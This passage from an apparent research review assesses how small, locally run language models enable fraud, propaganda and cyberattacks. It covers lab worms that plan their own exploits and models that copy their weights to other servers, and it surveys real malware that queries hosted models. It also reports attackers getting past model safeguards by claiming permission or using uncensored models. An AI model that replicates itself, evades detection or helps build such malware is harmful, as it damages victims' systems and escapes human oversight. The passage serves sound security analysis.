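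The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed, and calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a task at which 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

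The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to notice such mistakes. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

The trial has some bearing on small models even though it didn't include any. By early 2026, a 35B model that fits on a gaming card roughly matched o3, one of the models in the trial, on general tests. Such a model probably wouldn't have helped novices much more than the large models did, especially since small models recall facts less well and wrong details were already a problem with the large ones.

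The result is less useful for predicting what newer or better-equipped models can do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, because people are getting better at using AI, and specialised biology tools make fewer mistakes. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

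### How Puri estimates the computing for a campaign

A trial can show that an email or message works, but not how much computing a whole campaign takes. Puri estimated that amount for several kinds of fraud and propaganda, in the same paper as the leaderboard analysis of shrinking models.

The first step was to choose real campaigns and work out what a model would have to produce to repeat them. The table shows the ranges Puri used.

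| Campaign | Historical example | Output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Fraud against the company Ubiquiti in 2015, with losses of over $46 million | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens | 15–30 days |
| Political botnet | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days |
| Voice fraud | Phone scams that imitate a relative's voice | one spoken reply of 10–30 tokens | 1–2 seconds |
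| Fake nude images | DeepNude, an app from 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |

Puri then split each campaign into text, image and audio tasks. A voice scam, for example, needs one model to turn the victim's speech into text, a second to write a reply and a third to speak it. Next, Puri ran small models of each type on a V100, an older NVIDIA data-centre card, and measured the arithmetic and memory traffic for each task. The text models were Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, and the results were scaled to sizes between 2B and 30B. In simplified form:

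required speed = sum of the work for every item ÷ time available

Because nobody knows exactly how many emails an attacker would send or what size of model they would choose, Puri repeated the calculation many times with values picked at random from the ranges and kept the middle 95% of the results. Puri then multiplied the upper limit by ten, to allow for work such as researching victims or reasoning before each answer, and divided the lower limit by ten, to allow for more efficient software.

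For every campaign, one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a chip for desktop Macs, had enough speed and memory bandwidth for a large part of the resulting range. Ten V100s would cover even the upper limits, and Puri says they cost a few thousand dollars on eBay.

A simple calculation supports the general result. The largest botnet in the simulation writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. An RTX 5090 running a 27B model at 75 tokens per second could write them in 37 hours, for about $2.50 of electricity. A phone running a 9B model at 12 tokens per second would need less than ten days, if it didn't overheat.

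Voice fraud is more demanding because replies must come within seconds. Generating 30 tokens per second with a 30B model at 16 bits requires reading its 60 GB of weights 30 times each second. That takes 1,800 GB per second, about twice the bandwidth of either chip. At 4.5 bits per parameter, this falls to about 500 GB per second, within the bandwidth of a good gaming card.

Puri's comparison also leaves out memory capacity. A V100 has at most 32 GB, so the 30B model would have to be quantized to run on one.

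### The comparison with ordinary work

Puri also estimated that five ordinary jobs each need more computing than any of the campaigns. If so, a limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate research and business.

The table compares Puri's estimates with the total number of operations needed to generate the botnet's text, calculated from Puri's ranges assuming two operations per parameter per token.

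| Job | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening a day of email for 1,000 employees | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects for four hours in a self-driving car | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 1–10 million |
| Writing the posts for the simulated botnet | 10,000–600,000 |

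Puri's claim is too strong, because the botnet needs more computing than two of the ordinary jobs and its range overlaps with those of two others. Puri also miscalculates the figure for email screening, multiplying 1,000 employees by 100 emails of 100 tokens each and getting 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. With the correct number, email screening takes about 10,000 trillion operations, the same as the smallest botnet.

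Even after these corrections, the campaigns and the ordinary jobs need similar amounts of computing, so no one can tell them apart by the amount alone.

### Does it work if the computation fits?

The simulation estimates the cost of producing text, images and audio, on the assumption that they are good enough. Puri admits that nobody has fully proved this for models below 30 billion parameters, but expects their output to be good enough soon, if it isn't already.

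Later evidence partly supports this for text. Puri argued that small models could write effective phishing emails because several had overtaken Claude 3.5 in users' votes on Chatbot Arena. That evidence is indirect, since those users were voting for helpful answers rather than judging a fraud. The German trial is a direct test, and its 14B models worked, though less well than a person. For pictures and sound, Puri cites trials in which people recognised fake faces and fake speech only about 60% of the time. Those fakes came from specialised models far smaller than most language models.

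A campaign can fail even if its text is convincing. Puri's phishing simulation assumes that the attacker already controls employees' email accounts, which may be the hardest part of the crime. The Brexit botnet's 13,000 accounts posted an average of only five tweets each. A person could write five tweets in a few minutes, but creating that many accounts and keeping them from being blocked is a much larger job. The number of posts also doesn't measure how many people read them or changed their minds.

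Delivery also costs money. Heiding and colleagues assume that spam filters start to block a sending domain after about 100 emails, so an attacker has to keep buying new domains. At about $1 each, these add only about a cent per email. Getting people to read the emails is a bigger obstacle. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked on the email or claimed their gift card within a week, so many of the others may not have read it.

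The hardest part to estimate is turning a click into money. Heiding and colleagues use:

income per target = money per victim × share who click × share of clicks that pay

The income calculation uses $136 per victim, taken from industry estimates. For lack of data on fraud, it assumes that 2.35% of people who click become victims, which is the typical share of visits to ordinary online shops that end in a sale. With a click rate of 54%, the income is $1.72 per target. Computing, domains and one minute of work at Russian wages cost 14 cents per target. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 10,000 people to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of building the system.

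With the 10% click rate from the German trial, income falls to 32 cents per target, and the attacker needs about 90,000 targets to break even. If only 0.6% of clicks pay, the lowest rate in the calculation, income is 8 cents and the attacker loses money on every email. These estimates leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money. A thief who has a victim's bank password, for example, must move the money before the bank stops the transfer, using accounts that investigators can't easily trace.

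Automated writing therefore makes the most difference to crimes that used to require a lot of writing for each victim. A generic phishing campaign can reuse one template, so a model saves almost no work. Spear phishing by hand took Heiding and colleagues 34 minutes per target. Romance scams take far longer because the fraudster spends weeks gaining someone's trust, and most of that work is conversation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people each chatted with a human and an AI, believing both were human. When asked to do something, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human. The trial was very small and did not compare models of different sizes.

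## Laboratory attack software driven by locally run models

In 2026, four research teams tested how well attack software works when its model runs on the attacker's or victims' computers, where no provider can shut the model off. They studied a worm, malware that would carry a tiny model inside itself, a remote-access program, and misuse of the model supplied with the Chrome browser. All four teams worked in laboratories, on their own machines. The models completed many short steps but often failed at longer tasks, and much of the success came from the ordinary code around them.

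### A worm that plans its own attacks

Older worms used a fixed set of attacks to spread between computers. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier, so up-to-date computers were safe from it. A worm with a language model could instead examine each computer and write an attack to suit it.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm of this kind, developed mainly at the University of Toronto. The researchers used an open-weight model from 2025, which they don't name and didn't retrain, and quantized it to fit on one card with 80 GB of memory. A model with 40 billion parameters would fill such a card at 16 bits per parameter, so one that needed quantizing probably has about that many or more. That would put it at or above the limit of what a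 gaming card can run.

The program around the model divides each attack into stages and checks that each stage has succeeded before starting the next. It keeps notes on what the model has tried, handles routine jobs such as moving files, and supplies guidance when the model needs it. Guan and colleagues withheld the details that would help someone rebuild the worm and chose not to design it to evade detection.

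The researchers released the software on a closed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated office servers, workstations and small connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, such as a well-known software flaw or a default password, and none ran security software. The table shows the averages for 15 runs, each lasting seven days without human help.

| Stage | Machines | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous stage |
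|---|---|---|---|
| Found the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% | 95% |
| Gained elevated access | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| Started a new copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

The paper's introduction reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the percentage it exploited of the machines whose weakness it had found.

Single attempts to gain elevated access succeeded only 44% of the time. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable technique but carried it out incorrectly, for example by writing faulty code. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different infected machine. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, three attempts would be enough 82% of the time and five almost 95%. After a week, the worm still controlled only 70% of the machines, so some must have been much harder for the model than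 others. It had particular difficulty with web applications and Windows machines.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The surrounding program gave the model published information about these flaws, including exploit instructions for two of the three. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Poor factual recall is therefore less of a handicap when software can supply the right document. This matters because many real break-ins rely on known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed.

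Several times, the worm changed its own code after a failed attempt, so Guan and colleagues checked the infected machines directly instead of relying only on its logs. They also kept the controls that isolated the network outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't switch them off.

### Where the worm's model ran

Guan and colleagues describe the worm as a parasite that runs its model on the computers it takes over, so that each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The 15 main runs didn't test this part of the design, because the model ran on the researchers' own pool of 30 cards: 20 workstation cards with 96 GB of memory each and 10 data-centre cards with 80 GB each. The pool served all 15 runs at once, an average of two cards and about ten simultaneous requests per run.

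Five of the 33 machines represented computers with graphics cards but had no real cards during the main runs. When the worm took one over, it started more copies of its program while the model stayed in the pool. Infected machines sent their requests back through earlier copies to the first machine, which passed them to the pool. Disconnecting that first machine would have cut every copy off from the model, so the main runs don't support the claim that the worm has no single point of failure.

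In a separate test on real graphics cards, Guan and colleagues gave the worm administrator passwords for the five machines, so it didn't have to break in. Its task was to install the model and start a copy of itself that used that model. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), compared with 30 of 32 when the copy didn't have its own model. Most of the difference came from the work of setting up a large model, such as installing the right supporting software.

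The two experiments together allow a rough estimate of how many machines would have ended up running the model:

machines running the model = suitable machines × chance of break-in × chance of installing the model

For the test network, this gives 5 × 0.70 × 0.688 = 2.4, assuming that machines with graphics cards are as easy to break into as the others and that the worm tries to install the model once on each. That is close to the two cards per run in the pool, so the worm might eventually have supplied its own computing power. But it would have started with less of it and spread more slowly, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. In an office with only one suitable machine, the estimate falls to 0.48, and the worm would usually depend on a model running somewhere else.

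*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Palisade, provides better evidence that a model can copy itself. In its experiments, models had to break into a server and install a working copy of themselves there, all in one run. Qwen3.6-27B, the model Willison ran at home, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse the task. It broke in 28 times and copied its weights 27 times, but failed to get 11 of the copies running. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded in 4 of 31 runs, and its predecessor of the same size in none of 25.

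In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Each copy ran its own model, so the chain was self-sustaining. But the targets were far easier to attack than a real company's servers. Each had one simple flaw, no defences and login details stored where the model could find them, and the instructions named the target. Each server also had a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory.

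Air and colleagues ran their 27B model on the larger cards, but they say the result is within reach of consumer hardware because a 27B model fits on a gaming card. It does fit after quantization, but a gaming card would leave less room for the long record of commands and results that an agent builds up, and running out of that room was already a common reason for failure.

Local models can break into machines and copy themselves, but no experiment has shown a worm sustaining itself on ordinary office computers. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, the worm can seize control of an entire network and "every online device is a potential target". In the experiment, the worm failed, in an average run, to gain elevated access to ten of the 33 deliberately vulnerable machines.

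### How small the model can be

A worm that needs an 80 GB graphics card can't run its model on most computers. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether malware could carry a model small enough to run on almost any victim's machine without an internet connection. PromptLock, an earlier ransomware prototype, also used a local model but needed separate software to run it.

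Hortea and colleagues tested seven models, from about 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on two programming tasks that an intruder might need to do after breaking into a computer. One was to list the computer's files and folders, and the other was to write a backdoor, a program that lets the intruder return. The models wrote in Python, a very common language, and Lua, a rarer one. An automatic system ran each program and checked whether it worked.

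The main score is the chance that at least one of five attempts works. The researchers collected ten attempts for each request, counted the c that worked, and calculated:

chance = 1 − C(10 − c, 5) ÷ C(10, 5)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of the ten attempts work, the chance is 1 − 56 ÷ 252, or 78%. A model that usually fails can therefore get a high score. The score is still relevant because malware could test each program and discard the broken ones.

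The table gives scores averaged over ten repetitions of the experiment. In the last column, the request also spelled out the steps the program should take.

| Task | Under 300M | 360M | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.5B with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List files, Python | 0% | 54% | 81% | 72% | 99.8% |
| List files, Lua | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 91% |
| Backdoor, Python | 0% | 0% | 19% | 5% | 43% |
| Backdoor, Lua | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

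With a plain request, the simplest task became possible somewhere between 160 and 360 million parameters. The test included no models between 160 and 300 million. The Python backdoor needed at least half a billion parameters and was unreliable at every size. Only the 1.5B model had any success with Lua. Scores varied a lot between repetitions, and the differences among the three largest models on listing files in Python were not statistically significant.

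The thresholds depend on training as well as size. The 0.5B and 1.5B models specialise in programming, while the 360M model is general-purpose and two of the smallest are older research models that were not trained to follow instructions. A tiny model trained only for these tasks might succeed where these failed. Cisco's Antares showed how much task-specific training can improve a 1B model.

Spelling out the steps made the 1.5B model much better but the 0.5B model worse. The smaller model's score for listing files in Python fell from 81% to 20%. Giving the steps one at a time worked less well than giving them all at once. It cut the 1.5B model's score for the Lua backdoor from 90% to zero, probably because the model had more chances to make a mistake that spoiled the final program. Seeing its error messages helped the 1.5B model repair its code, but error messages did little for the smaller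 models.

Someone who can spell out the steps of a short program can usually write the program too, and a finished program works every time. A model's advantage is that it can write a different version on each computer, which makes the code harder to detect for antivirus software that looks for known pieces of code. Hortea and colleagues conclude that models of this size are not yet reliable enough to replace hand-written malware.

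They are also easy to notice. At 16 bits per parameter, the 1.5B model takes up 3 GB, whereas many malicious programs are a few megabytes. The researchers ran the models on a server card, so they didn't measure speed on a typical victim's machine. A good laptop could generate at most 40 tokens per second with this model, according to the bandwidth formula. A program of 1,000 tokens would take at least 25 seconds, and several failed attempts could keep the processor busy for minutes.

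### An 8B model in charge of remote access

Criminals use remote-access software to control a victim's computer. A person normally decides what to do next, but a local model could take over some of those decisions. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August with an 8B model tuned for security work, running on an ordinary Windows computer.

The model and a controlling program both ran on the attacker's side, not as software hidden on the victim's machine. The controlling program scanned the target, ranked its services by how promising they looked, checked the model's commands and reported the results back. The target was Metasploitable2, a virtual machine that teachers use for hacking lessons because it is full of known weaknesses. Each service counted as one task, and the model had to prove that it could run commands on the target.

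Over three runs of about four minutes each, the model completed 6 of 55 tasks, or 10.9%. It succeeded only on the same two services every time, one of which gave full control to anyone who connected. On the others, the model often picked the wrong tool, used options that didn't exist or treated a failure as progress. When the controlling program reported that an approach had failed, the model tended to repeat it in slightly different words.

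The model may have contributed nothing even to the two successes. The controlling program had already ranked the open service as the best target, and You and colleagues didn't run the program without the model for comparison. They say a simple rule that tried targets in ranked order might have done just as well. The model may also have memorised the answers, since guides to this target have been online for years.

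In the experiment by You et al., the local 8B model succeeded wherever the next step was obvious from the scan, not at random on a tenth of its attempts. Ordinary scanning tools can already find computers with such glaring weaknesses. This weakens the paper's argument that a one-in-ten success rate could still be dangerous because a local model can try thousands of computers at almost no cost. The experiment shows that the model can run in a loop with hacking tools, but not that it makes the tools more effective.

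### A model that is already installed

An attacker doesn't have to deliver a model if the victim's computer already has one. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, described an early prototype of attack software that works this way, built by the security company Dreadnode. The newsletter argued that because language models are so large, self-copying AI malware would have to be parasitic on the machines it infects.

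In *Living off the Local Model* (November 2026), Fleshman and Lucas studied Gemini Nano, a much more widespread model. Google's Chrome browser can download this 2 to 4 GB model for jobs such as summarising web pages. It processes text and images and runs entirely on the user's computer. Microsoft is adding similar features to its Edge browser and to some Windows PCs.

Fleshman and Lucas assume that an intruder can already run programs as an ordinary user, for example after a successful phishing email. They ask whether Gemini Nano could then help the intruder search the computer. Chrome is supposed to download the model only after the user takes some action on a page, but they found that this check didn't stop a program running on the same computer. Google declined to change it because Chrome's security rules don't cover attackers who already have that much access.

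On a laptop with an 8 GB graphics card, the model generated a response to a prompt in about 1.4 seconds. Without the card it took 3.7 seconds, so an ordinary office laptop would probably be fast enough for many jobs.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find files that contain passwords or keys, among realistic decoys | found 93%; 65% of flagged files were correct |
| The same, among ordinary program files | found 93%; 90% of flagged files were correct |
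| Recognise which of ten kinds of object a photo shows | 98% correct |
| Call the right software function with the right inputs | 90–92% correct |
| Recognise that no available function fits | 75% correct |

The 90% figure would be much lower on a real computer. If the ordinary-file test had as many files with secrets as without, like the decoy test, the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless files. Suppose 100 of a victim's 10,000 files contain a secret. The model would find 93 of them but also flag about 1,000 harmless files, so only about 8% of the flagged files would contain a secret. The intruder would still have only about a ninth as many files to search, after about four hours of processing with the graphics card. But an intruder could instead use an ordinary program that searches for password-like text, so these scores don't measure uplift.

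Fleshman and Lucas also gave the model a longer task: read a password from a simulated webcam picture, open a locked archive, find which of five files contained a secret key, and copy that file to another folder. When they gave it only a general goal, it succeeded in 60% of trials. With a numbered plan and a checklist that the surrounding program updated, it succeeded in 41 of 50, or 82%. In two of the nine failures, it copied the wrong file. In the other seven, it misread the password at first and had used most of its 20 permitted steps by the time it read the password correctly.

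The model could follow a plan but was poor at making one, and it played no part in breaking into the computer. The experiment shows that an intruder who is already inside and knows what to look for can get help from a browser's model without contacting an AI provider.

### What the surrounding program contributes

Much of the success in these studies came from code that people wrote in advance. Guan and colleagues report that a simpler design, which gave the model one general instruction and free use of all the tools, failed quickly because the model lost track of its goal. The model also kept making errors when it tried to install copies of the worm without help. The 88% success rate came after the researchers wrote tools for that job and left the model to handle unexpected problems.

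Guan and colleagues conclude that models small enough for one graphics card already reason well enough to be dangerous but lack information, which software can supply. The three recent flaws partly support this. But even with this help, faulty execution was still the worm's most common failure, so the model's own ability remains a limit. Hortea and colleagues' results also suggest this, since the steps that helped their 1.5B model only confused a smaller one.

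An attacker who downloads a small model still needs someone with security and programming skills to build the program around it. Once that program exists, others can copy it as easily as the model, and swapping in a better model takes little extra work. Testing a model without such a program can therefore underestimate what a skilled group could do with it, and a successful prototype is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

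The studies also show a trade-off between a model's ability and the number of machines that can run it. The models that most reliably broke into computers ran on 80 GB cards, which few offices have. Gemini Nano runs on ordinary laptops, but Fleshman and Lucas tested it only on tasks that come after a break-in. On its blog, CleverHans, the Toronto lab says it expects the computing power available to such worms to grow as more consumer devices become able to run language models. If small models keep improving as they have on general tests, the trade-off will also weaken.

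### What a defended network would change

The laboratory networks lacked most of the defences that a well-run company has. In the Toronto experiment, every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other machine. A real network would mix a few weak machines with many secure ones, on which the worm would waste time. In the experiment, the worm took about five days to spread to half of the 33 machines because it needed hundreds of answers from the model for each target. If those 33 machines were scattered among 297 secure ones that took just as long to examine, reaching half of the vulnerable ones could take around 50 days with the same graphics cards.

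That would give defenders much more time than they had with older worms, which can spread through a network in minutes. But faster cards and models would shorten that time. Air and colleagues' model needed only 30 to 60 minutes per copy on their easy targets, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers the Toronto worm stronger evidence that such software can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed. It adds that familiar measures would still interrupt the worm's spread: installing fixes, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and dividing the network into sections. If the Toronto network had been divided into three sealed sections of 11 machines, for example, the worm could have reached at most 11. The worm also collected passwords on one machine and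 tried them on others, which works only where people reuse passwords.

Fixing one weakness does less against this worm than it did against WannaCry, because this worm can look for another. A company has to remove most of its easily exploited weaknesses rather than one well-known flaw. None of the four studies measured how a model would cope with defenders who respond during an attack. The 8B model tended to repeat failed commands, which suggests that small models would cope badly, but a better model might adapt.

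### What defenders could detect

Running a model locally avoids traffic to an AI company but leaves other traces, most obviously the model file. Air and colleagues' largest model was about 119 GB and would take at least 16 minutes to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. Such a transfer would stand out in most offices, though not in a company that works with AI every day. A 3 GB model would take less than half a minute, and a browser's built-in model comes from Google as part of a normal download.

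A running model also needs a lot of memory and keeps the graphics card or processor busy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports that software can read an NVIDIA card's load, memory use and power draw once a second without measurably slowing it down. The study tried to detect model training, which is a different workload from running a model, and it does not show that these measurements can distinguish an attacker's model from a game or a legitimate assistant.

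Network traffic can instead reveal infected machines that can't run the model. In the Toronto design, infected computers without a suitable card send their questions to other infected computers. An office printer or camera that suddenly exchanges long messages with a server would be suspicious. Other signs are the worm's systematic attempts to log in with stolen passwords and the login keys it installed on the machines it took over. Guan and colleagues warn that a criminal could design a worm to hide such signs.

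Misuse of Chrome's model is harder to notice because no prompts travel over the internet and people use the browser every day. Windows Defender, Microsoft's security software, flagged a fuller version of Fleshman and Lucas's program because it resembled a known attack kit, but missed a simpler version. Fleshman and Lucas suggest watching for a script that starts the browser with a separate user profile, and for model files in a profile that never downloaded them. They haven't checked how often harmless software does the same. Companies that don't need the built-in model can disable it, though they lose the features that depend on it. Two of the four Chrome settings that Fleshman and Lucas examined disabled the model completely.

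## What has been observed in real attacks

Criminals and spies use language models, but none of the confirmed attacks described below is known to have involved a model running on the attacker's own hardware. Where investigators could identify the model, it ran on a company's servers. This is limited evidence that attackers avoid local models, because investigators often can't identify the model, and local models are the hardest to trace.

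### PromptLock, a false alarm

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. On 26 August 2025, the security company ESET reported the "first known AI-powered ransomware", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The program, which ESET called PromptLock, used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write new attack scripts as it ran. ESET had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking.

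Two days later, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack by itself.

ESET had said from the start that it had seen no actual attacks and that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept. Some coverage was less careful. The URL of CyberInsider's article includes "discovered in the wild", although the article describes an unfinished experiment. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards also has an entry for the prototype, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), which notes that it caused no harm. A count of attacks based on headlines or database entries could easily include PromptLock by mistake.

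The word "local" was also misleading, because PromptLock neither contains the model nor downloads it to the victim's computer. The Hacker News (2025) reported ESET's explanation that an attacker could instead connect the victim's network to a separate server running gpt-oss-20b. The model would be local to the attacker, and the victim's computer would need no graphics card. But the malware would depend on a network connection, which defenders could detect or cut.

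### LAMEHUG and its hosted open-weight model

The clearest example of a real attack using an open-weight model came a month before PromptLock. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, received reports of emails from hacked accounts that impersonated ministry officials. The emails targeted government bodies and carried malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG (The Hacker News, 2025). A week later, CERT-UA published its findings and attributed the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group (Mishcon de Reya, *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks*, 2025).

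Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report by the company's threat intelligence group, describes the same malware under the name PROMPTSTEAL. The program was disguised as an image generator. While the victim used it, it prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to generate Windows commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. It ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers. Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

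A quantized model of this size fits on one gaming graphics card, so APT28 could have run it on its own hardware. Instead, it used a copy on outside servers through Hugging Face's paid API, probably with stolen access keys. This meant the attackers didn't have to run a server, and if the keys were stolen, the bill and account records would lead to the keys' owners. But cancelling the keys could have stopped the malware from getting new commands.

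It isn't clear that the model helped much. The commands were routine, and a programmer could have written them into the malware in advance. Generating them with a model may have helped the malware evade antivirus software, but the published accounts don't show that the attackers stole more as a result.

### Sorting the other cases

Google's 2025 report describes two other malware families that used a model while running. PROMPTFLUX prompted Gemini, Google's closed model, to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software would miss it. It was still in testing and couldn't break into a computer. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. QUIETVAULT stole programmers' login tokens in real attacks, then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. The report doesn't identify the model those tools used.

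The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes several more cases. PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and carries out the taps and swipes that Gemini returns. HONESTCUE requests code from Gemini that is hard to detect. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which suspected Russian groups used against Ukrainian organisations, contain harmless, model-generated filler code to hide the malicious parts. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform.

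Google also found criminals planning a mass attack that would use a previously unknown flaw in a server management tool. Google has high confidence that a model helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the attack script contained an invented severity score. It doesn't believe the model was Gemini, but doesn't say which model was used.

Investigators had the same difficulty with an ordinary break-in at a company on 3 June 2026. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials and ran a script that mapped the company's network. The security company Huntress concluded that a model had written the script, because it contained a placeholder server name, too many backup methods and excessive colours, according to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026). Such signs show that a model was probably involved, but not which one, because many models write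 like this.

Investigators have identified the model in some other cases. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its closed model Claude to carry out much of the hacking in an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002. They broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. In September 2026, Cisco's security researchers described CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that queries four AI services (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) before each action. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that the malware can keep running if one of the services stops working. Using several providers gives an attacker some of the reliability of a local model without the hardware needed to run one.

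In November 2026, an attacker's AI agent published a fake version of a small Llama model on Hugging Face that contained a password-stealing program. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and leaked the agent's keys. The security company JFrog learned that the agent used GPT-5.4, a closed model, only because of this leak. Hugging Face disabled the agent's uploads that day, and JFrog found no real victims, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

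The table sorts these cases by where the model ran.

| Where the model ran | Confirmed in real attacks | Prototypes, tests, foiled plans or no confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own hardware | none | PromptLock |
| Open-weight model on a company's servers | LAMEHUG | none |
| Closed service | GTG-1002 | PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE, PROMPTSPY, JFrog's agent |
| Several services of both kinds | none | CLOSEDQUORUM |
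| Not identified | QUIETVAULT, CANFAIL, LONGSTREAM, the agents in East Asia, Huntress's script | the server-tool flaw |

The model is known in only two of the seven confirmed cases, and both of those models were hosted. Two cases are very little evidence of how often attackers use local models. If half of all attackers used local models, and investigators could identify local and hosted models equally well, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both identified cases involved hosted models. The table also covers only well-documented cases, so it is not a complete count.

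### What the AI companies see

AI companies have data on many more cases, but only from their own services. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which is closer to what the laboratory worms do. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

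Adding these 832 accounts to the table would make closed services look overwhelmingly dominant, but only because Anthropic can't ban someone for using a local model. The accounts also aren't a random sample of Anthropic's bans, because Guru and colleagues chose those with enough detail to classify.

One company's records can also miss part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly seem to combine several models. In one case, Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to plan automated phishing that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI could see the planning but not what happened on DeepSeek. The accounts could have been planning to use either DeepSeek's hosted service or its downloadable weights.

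Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor store a log of the user's requests on the computer where they run. Cisco's researchers collected these logs from attackers' machines, which let them study the use of more than one company's tools. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, reports that most attackers got past the models' safeguards without sophisticated tricks, often by claiming to have permission. When a model refused, one attacker switched to an "uncensored" version, which did the task. This is the closest these reports come to evidence of an attacker running a model locally, but the uncensored model could have been running on somebody else's server.

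Skill also appears to matter a great deal. In the logs, beginners made malicious programs that worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them, while experts built far more capable ones. Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between an attacker's skill and the rest of Anthropic's risk score. The two findings are compatible, because the score measures how worrying the use of Claude was, not whether an attack would succeed. If the Cisco finding also holds for small local models, they will be more useful to experts than to beginners, as the laboratory studies suggest.

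### What criminals buy

Criminals also sell each other AI tools. Google's 2025 report found that almost every notable tool advertised on English- and Russian-language criminal forums offered help with phishing. Many had a free version with advertisements and paid subscriptions with extra features. This pricing is typical of online services, whose customers don't need to run a model at home.

The sellers may not run their own models either. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examined Xanthorox, which its sellers promoted as an independent AI model but which relied on commercial services whose safeguards they had bypassed. This design suggests that a hosted model was easier to supply or worked better. An advertisement for an unrestricted private model therefore suggests that criminals want one outside the big companies' control, but it isn't evidence that they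 run one locally.

Attackers work hard to get access to hosted models. Google's May 2026 report describes groups that register paid accounts automatically, pool many accounts behind one connection, and replace those that get banned. They would have less reason to do this if small local models met their needs.

### Model servers left open to the internet

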